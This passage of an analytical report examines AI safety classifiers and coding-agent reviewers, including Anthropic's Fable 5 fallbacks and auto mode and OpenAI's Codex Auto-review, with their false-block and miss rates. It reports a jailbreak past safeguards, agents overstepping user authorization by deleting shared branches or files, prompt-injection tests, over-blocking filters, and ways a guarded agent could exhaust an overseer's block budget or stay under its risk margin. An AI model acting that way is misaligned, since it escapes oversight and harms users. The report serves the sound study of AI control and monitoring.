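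Anthropic reversed the decision almost immediately and apologised. Flagged requests on this subject would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on biology and cybersecurity. Willison's later post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can test them for ways around them, so they have to be robust. Hidden safeguards can be narrower, it said, which had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. In a longer copy of the statement, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company also warned that the change would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

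The explanation is plausible, but it leaves out how a company learns about its false blocks. Users who see a fallback can report it, and Anthropic uses those reports to adjust its classifiers. Users who get a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task, so complaints would stay rare even if the safeguard often made mistakes. Nobody outside the company could have checked its claim about false positives.

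A hidden false block can also do more damage than a visible refusal, because a researcher may build on the weakened answer without knowing to try another tool. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but called hiding it a serious mistake.

### More false blocks after the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the events, reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

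The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is probably because programmers fixing code search it for flaws, as attackers do. Anthropic describes what the technique gave access to as routine defensive work, so a classifier trained to block the technique will tend to flag ordinary debugging too.

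These extra blocks may prevent very little harm directly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. When the new classifier fires, the request goes to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 then gives the same help, the intervention has delayed the user without reducing the risk.

Anthropic replies that these requests fall inside a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and it made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then gets answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by that time were of this minor kind.

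The rule for a single decision treats the chance of harm as fixed, so it leaves out a benefit of the margin. Attackers adapt to the filter, and blocking a harmless request can make a harmful one harder to get through. How wide the margin should be depends on how much harder it makes an attack. Anthropic's account illustrates the idea with diagrams but doesn't quantify this benefit.

The episode also gave the company a strong reason to prefer false blocks to misses. Customers had lost access to its newest models for nearly three weeks because of a single publicised miss, which by Anthropic's account exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. An unnecessary block in a debugging session has no comparable consequence for the company.

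### Fewer interventions in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. At launch, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests to Fable. It had since rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

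The reduction applies only to biology, so the effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology caused 60% of the fallbacks in a chat app and 10% in a coding tool, the total would drop by 51% in the chat app and 8.5% in the coding tool.

The announcement doesn't give the miss rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a classifier that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from a more permissive threshold. Suppose users send 100 harmful biology requests among a much larger number of harmless ones.

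| Filter | Requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Later, if it distinguishes requests better | 1,500 | 99 | 1 |
| Later, if it is mainly more permissive | 1,500 | 80 | 20 |

Either of the later filters would produce 85% fewer fallbacks. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful research content and on dual-use content, which could serve good or bad ends. That statement is some evidence for the second row, but it isn't a measurement. The rewritten constitution also makes real improvement likely, because Sharma and colleagues had earlier reduced false blocks in a similar way without letting more attacks through.

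In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with changes to the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Blocking these searches was correct under the old rules, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Elsewhere, the same announcement describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives.

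The description of the 85% biology figure also changed, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. These quantities could differ considerably, since a filter might stop flagging most health questions while still blocking nearly all research.

Anthropic did publish some evidence on misses. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations as well as automated testing, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Such tests show how hard it is for a skilled attacker to defeat the filters, but not what share of ordinary harmful requests gets through or whether that share rose when the filters became more permissive.

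How much the safeguards hinder users is easier to estimate. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards probably lowered Fable's benchmark results.

Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". According to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic has a reason to reduce false blocks because it can lose customers over them, but training a classifier only to catch misuse doesn't penalize false blocks.

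Anthropic set the boundary wide at launch and widened it for coding after the export controls, then narrowed it for biology in August and for cybersecurity in September. It chose and announced each change. This record from June to September doesn't fit a filter that steadily becomes stricter by itself.

### Holding back the next models

In November, Anthropic became more restrictive with its newest models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) adds that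 the company wants time for better testing and security work, to make the models harder to misuse.

Anthropic had rejected this course for Fable 5. In August, it explained that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months, while a very broad biology filter let people in other fields use it straight away. A pause is a much wider intervention than that filter because it stops every request to the new model, harmless or not. People can still use the models they already have, so each user loses only the improvement. The June launch placed most of the burden of caution on biologists and security researchers, whereas a pause spreads it across everyone who would have used the new model.

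## Reviewers that approve or deny a coding agent's commands

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A bad command can delete work or publish a password, so by default both products stop and ask the user before risky steps. Each permission prompt is an intervention because the agent can't continue until the user answers.

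Users can stop the approval prompts by switching the checks off. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a middle option, in which an AI reviewer answers most of the requests for the user. OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still switch the reviewer off if they find it too strict, so its false blocks can make the agent less safe as well as less useful.

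### The two stages of auto mode

Many actions never reach the reviewer, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Operations that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, go ahead immediately. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can inspect them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). Users can also approve narrow kinds of command in advance, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores advance approvals broad enough to allow almost any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review.

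Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier. The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its written instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and sending internal data outside, and a short list of exceptions. It checks the rules, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorized the action.

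Under the classifier's strict standard for authorization, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, the second stage gets the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and its answer is final. As in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers for chat, a false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage can behave almost as if interventions had no downside.

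Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. The overeager actions in the second set came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorized.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
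| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless calls that need review, the first stage alone would block about 17, while the two stages together would block fewer than one on average.

Misses rise because the second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged. About 10 of the 17 percentage points therefore come from dangerous actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. By accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks, Anthropic implicitly decided how much a false block matters relative to a miss.

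In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed its benefits.

The 17% figure is rough because it corresponds to nine misses out of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The 6.6% figure is probably an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run without checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every command carefully.

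### What the reviewer needs to know

Anthropic also compared versions of the classifier that read different parts of the session. The released version reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Leaving out the explanations prevents a persuasive but wrong justification from swaying the decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

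Another variant, which received only the commands, had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, so Anthropic rejected it.

A classifier that can't see users' messages has the same problem as a shield whose model merges safe and dangerous cells, because it has to treat similar commands alike. Suppose agents propose 100 deletions of shared branches, and users asked for 90 of them in their messages. Without those messages, the classifier either blocks the 90 deletions that users wanted or allows the 10 that nobody wanted.

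Anthropic published no error rates for this variant, but *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) measured a similar effect in a small test. Fokou built an open-source guard that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, a small classifier and a language model. Fokou gave it 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software and sending email, and at its strictest setting it blocked 18 of them.

The small classifier caused 14 of these false blocks. Its training data included text written to hijack language models, and it mistook ordinary files and emails for such text. Its confidence in these mistakes was 1.00, so a higher threshold would not have prevented them. The language model caused the other four. It received only the proposed action, not the conversation, so it couldn't tell what the commands were for.

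With the default settings, seven types of action skip the small classifier and go to the language model. The guard then blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and stopped 277 of 280 attacks. The strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked more than a third of the legitimate actions. Because the test had only 50 legitimate actions, the true rate of false blocks at the default settings could be as high as 6%. Fokou also improved the rules after early runs exposed gaps, so the guard may perform worse on new cases.

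A reviewer can also use facts about a command's context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two that its classifier now receives: whether the destination is public, private or trusted when the agent is about to send code somewhere, and whether there is any unsaved work when a command could discard it.

Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found weaknesses in the classifier. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report how the changes affected false blocks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking more.

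### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs inside a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and, by default, blocks its network access. Actions within those limits need no approval. To go beyond them, for example to fetch a web page, the agent has to request approval. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request.

This reviewer is named Guardian in the code, as the file paths in OpenAI's *Auto-review* show, and in the November 2026 release notes collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Unlike auto mode's classifier, Guardian reads the agent's visible messages and tool output. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This gives it more evidence about what an action would affect, but also exposes it to any misleading text the agent has read or written.

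*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review, and manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. Guardian approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

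In a sample from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that Guardian approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% are not necessarily false blocks, because users sometimes approve commands they shouldn't. Guardian also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

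These results aren't comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. The two companies' samples of ordinary work also differ, so the 0.9% and 0.4% rates don't show which reviewer makes more false blocks.

OpenAI also reports that Guardian caught 96.1% of the cases in a harder test, in which a case counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it. This scoring rewards false blocks. A reviewer that denied 0.9% of actions at random would "catch" about 36% of cases with 50 reviewed actions each.

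How much a reviewer adds also depends on the agent it watches. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios in which outside content contained harmful instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer, and 5.83% with Auto-review. With recent Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none with it.

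Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to prevent in this test. If that were the only threat, the harm from even rare false blocks might outweigh the benefit of auto mode, so the case for it depends more on stopping overeager actions and honest mistakes. The comparison between the companies is also weak because both products used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs instead of their own, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

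OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee safety, because human and automated testers found ways to mislead it. It also can't catch harm that the agent does inside the sandbox. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a writable scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. The reviewer then can't wrongly block them, and it doesn't become more lenient about other actions.

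### What happens after repeated denials

Both products let the agent continue after a single denial. They give it the reviewer's reason and tell it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases. A false block therefore often causes little more than a retry, so c in the rule for a single decision is small and a fairly cautious reviewer can be worthwhile.

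Repeated denials have stronger consequences.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Result | The user has to approve actions, or the program ends if it is running without a user | Codex shows a warning and ends the current turn |

A turn is the agent's work on one message from the user, and Auto-review counts denials separately for each turn.

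When a coding agent reaches its limit on denials, it stops or needs a person's approval, whereas an overseer that has used up its cap on takeovers can no longer block anything.

The limits mainly guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but they also help when the reviewer is wrong, because after three denials the user can find out what the problem is. In practice, false blocks are related, because an agent that needs one particular command may try several versions of it and be denied for the same mistaken reason each time. Three in a row are therefore more likely than the roughly six in 100 million chance that would result if each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked.

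Auto mode's limit of 20 blocks is the same however long the session is. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach it after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Auto-review's second limit is a rate of denials, so it doesn't penalize long tasks this way.

Auto-review users can also approve a denied action for one retry. Guardian still reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In auto mode, the agent can ask the user for permission after a block. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, permission isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

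Auto-review also treats a timeout differently from a denial. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent could mistake a slow connection for evidence of danger.

### A new prompt that lasted four days

A reviewer that follows written instructions can change as soon as its developer rewrites them. OpenAI released Codex 0.144.0 on 9 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). On 13 July, version 0.144.2 restored Guardian's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour. OpenAI's release note, quoted in Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, describes this as "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that it undid a change to the instructions that had made something worse.

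Vaughan writes that the new prompt led Guardian to block ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as if they were data theft. The quoted release note doesn't mention uploads or false blocks. The user complaints Vaughan lists concern a different OpenAI classifier, which looks for signs of hacking in conversations. The regression might have caused false blocks, misses or a technical fault.

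Even if it did cause false blocks, it would not be an example of drift, because the change came with a new version and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old one.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Before these reviewers existed, the main check on a coding agent was the user's answer to each permission prompt. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless.

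Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they look at plans more carefully, though they may reject some plans because they prefer a different design, not because they noticed a danger.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which ran the sessions in a coding environment made for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

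The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. If neither changed its decisions, requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point, and it would have required a prompt at every step.

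The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. If the prompts themselves caused the decline, each unnecessary one makes the user a little less likely to notice a dangerous command.

The study has several limits:

- Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned and published it.
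- The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. They did know that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode caught 83% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, where the danger often depended on what the user had meant.
- Anthropic reported only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

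The low false-block rate comes from the earlier test on Anthropic's staff. The two results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving commands out of habit, but no single published test measures both wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals for people and the classifier on the same work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is consistent with the study's results, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

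The study also raises the question of how carefully users decide when auto mode reaches its limit on denials and hands decisions back to them. A user who knows that the reviewer has just refused three actions may pay more attention than one facing a fiftieth routine prompt, but the study didn't test that situation.

### When people switch the checks off

Some users stop answering prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

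Many of these rules allow any command that starts a program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had rules like these. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections off.

In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had turned on Full Access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox or Auto-review, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. The statement doesn't include the number of sessions in each mode, so it doesn't show how much a sandbox or Auto-review reduces the risk.

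Fokou makes a similar argument, comparing reviewers that produce false blocks to overly aggressive antivirus software that people turned off. Neither company has published an experiment that varies a reviewer's strictness and counts how many people disable it. The evidence so far shows that people avoid frequent prompts, but not how many false blocks from an automated reviewer they would tolerate.

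A strict reviewer could catch fewer dangerous actions overall than a milder one if more users switch it off. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions when it is running, but a quarter of users switch it off. If dangerous actions are equally common among all users, it catches 71% of them overall. If a milder reviewer catches 83% when it is running and 5% of users switch it off, it catches 79% overall. A developer who counts misses only in sessions where the reviewer is running would still choose the strict one.

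## How to specify and audit an overseer's objective

The developers in the eight cases penalised different things, and the cost of an intervention fell on different parties.

| Case | What the objective penalises | Who pays for an intervention | What happens instead | Do developers measure false blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers of learning robots and cars | Violations, disagreement or lost value | The overseer in DESTA, the learner in EGPO, SAILR and TS2C | The overseer's own action or a backup policy | Mostly no, they count takeovers |
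| Shields | Any violation the model allows | Usually nobody | Another safe action | Rarely |
| Side-effect penalties | Changes from a baseline | The agent, through lost reward | The agent chooses another action | Through tests such as the sushi belt |
| Pessimistic learning | High values for poorly recorded actions | Nobody | A more familiar action | Only indirectly |
| Filters with one-sided feedback | Both kinds of mistake | The lender, through lost profit | A refusal | Only by accepting some rejected cases |
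| Chat models | Harmful replies and, in newer training, unhelpful ones | The user and, in newer training, the model | A refusal or a partial answer | Yes, with sets of harmless prompts |
| Classifiers around Fable 5 | Mainly missed misuse | The user | An answer from a weaker model | Anthropic mostly publishes all interventions |
| Reviewers of coding agents | Breaches of written rules | The user and the agent | The agent looks for a safer way | Yes, on the companies' own work |

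In most of these cases, the developer sees misses as accidents or bad publicity, while false blocks mostly harm someone else. Two experiments changed only the pressure against intervening. One removed EGPO's limit on takeovers, and the other varied the penalty for interventions by traffic-light shields. In both, too little pressure made the overseer harmful.

These cases are only partly alike. The lender lacks information, and penalizing refusals would not supply it. A badly chosen side-effect penalty harms bystanders instead of the guarded agent. Chat models and classifiers also face people who adapt to them, unlike the hazards in a driving simulator.

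### Five ways to write the objective

A penalty per intervention is the simplest remedy, but to set it the developer has to measure the harm of a false block in the same units as the harm of a miss. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses exercises in which a model has to check whether it has both losses before it decides. In one, the loss is 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss, and the chance of the event is 30%. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better. If the loss for a false alarm were 40, the expected loss for acting would be 28 and holding back would be better, so the loss for a miss is not enough on its own to decide.

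An overseer that is penalized for each intervention can reduce its total penalty by making fewer but larger interventions. Suppose the penalty is 5 per intervention and a robot's task contains ten risky steps. Blocking them one by one adds up to a penalty of 50, while switching the robot off at the start incurs only 5 and prevents the same harm. The overseer will therefore switch the robot off, although this destroys the whole task. To avoid this, the penalty has to reflect what an intervention destroys. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) counts the resources each intervention uses against a budget and reports the number of interventions separately.

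If developers set a budget for interventions, they have to predict how many dangerous moments a task will contain, but they don't have to choose a penalty for each block. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) tests such a budget in software that corrects a person's control inputs. The software is given the number of corrections it has left in the episode. Once none are left, it can only accept the person's input, and it is penalized if it still tries to intervene. A looser budget limits only the average number of interventions. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) notes that a developer can write this kind of budget as an equivalent penalty for each intervention.

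A hard budget can make an overseer allow a dangerous action to save a block for later. Suppose it has one block left and sees an action with a 30% chance of causing a harm of 100. It estimates an 80% chance that a later action will carry a 50% chance of the same harm. Using the block now would prevent an expected harm of 30, while saving it would prevent 40, so the overseer allows the current action. In one case out of five, the later danger never comes and the block goes unused. Rewarding unused blocks makes this worse. With a bonus of 35 for each one, the overseer would allow the 30% risk even if it expected no further danger.

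The guarded agent can also exploit a hard budget by taking harmless actions that look suspicious until the overseer has no blocks left. The overseer then can't block what the agent does next.

A developer can also cap the share of dangerous actions that the overseer misses, and then choose the overseer that meets the cap with the fewest false blocks. This requires test examples that resemble the dangerous actions the overseer will encounter. A single cap also treats all misses alike. Suppose a test contains 95 actions that expose an unimportant file and five that delete a customer database. If the deletions look most like ordinary work, an overseer can meet a 5% cap with the fewest false blocks by letting all five through. Separate caps for minor and severe harms would prevent this.

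Overman and Bayati cap violations as a share of all rounds. This share is easier to observe, but an agent can dilute it by adding enough trivial, harmless steps. Late reports also weaken the guarantee. If reports can arrive up to 50 rounds late, the limit on the average violation rate after 1,000 rounds rises by about 5 percentage points. But the method adapts well to sudden changes. When the researchers raised the share of agents with secret instructions from 20% to 80% partway through a test, the method's violation rate stayed within about 2 points of the target, while a rule that adjusted a majority vote among the reviewers went well above it.

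An overseer that intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the fallback by a set margin, as in Wagener and colleagues' SAILR, needs risk estimates for both. SAILR's safety guarantee requires the fallback to be safe from the starting position, but not from every position. The guarantee is sensitive to errors in the risk estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.0005 adds about 0.1 to the upper limit on the probability of failure.

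An agent can stay just below the margin at every step. If the margin is 0.01 and each of 50 steps adds an independent risk of 0.009, the chance of at least one failure is about 36%, yet the overseer never intervenes. The overseer can also intervene too readily if the developer leaves harm that follows an intervention out of its objective, such as harm to a patient who goes without medical advice after a chat model refuses.

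Finally, the developer can give the overseer a milder option, such as asking a person. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with failed software tests at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A failure may come from a real fault in a new code change or from a test that sometimes fails for no good reason. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of work, removing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. On average, ignoring the failure wastes the least time if the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, removing the change does if the chance is above 75%, and asking does in between.

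The milder option also makes errors in the risk estimate matter less. If the estimate is 30% and the true figure is 50%, asking is still the best choice. Without that option, the overseer would remove the change only if the estimate were above one third, so the same error would lead it to ignore the failure, with an expected loss of one hour instead of half an hour.

Mild interventions can multiply because each one seems minor. If the objective gives no weight to the 15 minutes each question takes from a person, asking is the best choice at every level of risk between 0 and 100%. Two hundred questions would take 50 hours, and the person would probably read the later ones less carefully. Some of auto mode's interventions go to the agent instead, so they don't take up the person's time. For example, Anthropic says that when one Claude agent hands work back to another, a classifier that detects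 a possible problem adds a warning and still passes the results on.

### Estimating risk before applying the cost

All five forms depend on an estimate of risk, and a designer may want to ask one language model for both the estimate and the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether the downsides of a decision then affect the estimate. They used 720 code changes that an AI agent had written for 360 software problems. Each problem had one change that passed the project's tests and one that failed.

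Four AI reviewers estimated the chance that each change would fail and decided whether to accept it. One version of the prompt stated that both mistakes cost 1. Another stated that accepting a failing change cost 10 and rejecting a good one still cost 1. A reviewer should reject a change when its chance of failure is at least

cost of a false block / (cost of a miss + cost of a false block).

This gives a threshold of 50% for equal weights and 1/11, or about 9.1%, for the unequal ones. The earlier rule, p > c/L, would give 10% for the unequal weights because it penalizes every intervention, not only mistaken ones. The probability estimate should be the same in both cases, because the code and the evidence are the same.

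The estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation, since the reviewers also gave different answers when given the same prompt twice. Beyond that variation, the new costs moved the estimates by 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek's model the difference could be due to chance. Three of the four reviewers reported lower risks on average when the cost of a miss was higher, which is the opposite of excessive caution. Mistral's model sometimes seemed to copy the threshold from the prompt. It reported exactly that number as the risk in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt included it, and in none of the matching cases where the prompt didn't.

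To find out how much this mattered, Kudum and colleagues used ordinary code to apply the 9.1% threshold to both sets of estimates. The table gives the average loss per problem. Rejecting both changes always gives a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions at the unequal costs | Threshold applied to estimates made at unequal costs | Threshold applied to estimates made at equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
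| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Estimates from the equal-cost prompt led to much better decisions for every reviewer. But no reviewer did better than rejecting everything, and they accepted at most 2.25% of the changes. The researchers also built a system that prompted for a risk estimate without mentioning costs, combined it with another model's score and applied the threshold in code. At equal costs, this system accepted between 57.5% and 67.5% of the changes and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per problem. At the unequal costs, it accepted none.

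Separating the two steps therefore kept the estimates from changing with the penalties, but it couldn't improve the estimates, which were weak. With these estimates, and with a miss penalized ten times as heavily as a false block, rejecting everything was the best policy. That result partly reflects the test set, in which half of the changes failed. If failures were rarer, accepting more changes could be worthwhile. The prompts also varied the penalties and the printed threshold together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them affected the estimates.

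A separate estimate is also easier to reuse. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) considers a system that sends an AI's answer to a human reviewer when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review, measured as a share of the loss that review would prevent. A 30% chance of a fault justifies review if the cost is 20% of that loss, but not if it is 40%. Using the true probability gives the lowest expected cost whatever the cost of review, so an organisation with a good estimate can change the cost it assigns to review without estimating the risk again. The estimate is less reusable when people adapt to the filter, because changing the threshold can then change the risk of the requests that arrive.

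A developer who leaves the decision to a language model can at least check which threshold it applies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds the estimated probability at which a model is equally likely to act or not, and compares it with the threshold in the model's instructions. The instructions come in three versions, which state the same problem as a probability, as how bad each of the two mistakes would be, or as a bet. If the model's threshold differs between versions, the wording is affecting its caution.

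### Sharing the cost of asking

*The Oversight Game* gives the agent and the overseer the same objective, so each loses when the other spends effort on an unnecessary check. A fixed policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to go ahead or ask, and a human overseer simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. A check takes place only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action runs. A check can let the action run, replace it or shut the system down.

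In the paper's first experiment, both players lose 50 when an unsafe action runs, 0.1 when the agent asks and 0.1 when the human oversees. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe with probability p, and a check always makes it safe. Their expected rewards, leaving later steps aside, are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes ahead | −50p | −50p − 0.1 |
| Agent asks | −50p − 0.1 | −0.2 |

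A check is worthwhile when 50p exceeds 0.2, which means when p is above 0.4%. Both players receive the full penalty, which discourages the overseer from checking harmless actions and the agent from seeking unnecessary help. The two separate penalties in the delivery-robot example served the same purposes.

However, the two players can get stuck not checking, even when both would do better if they both checked. If p is 10%, each gets −0.2 when both check and −5 when neither does. But if the human always trusts, an agent that starts asking gets −5.1, because asking alone changes nothing. A human who starts overseeing an agent that never asks also gets −5.1. The paper proves that there is a safe combination of policies with the lowest checking penalties, and that neither player can improve on it by a change that keeps the system safe. It also relies on an earlier proof that learning leads to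 a stable combination, but that could be the one in which nobody checks.

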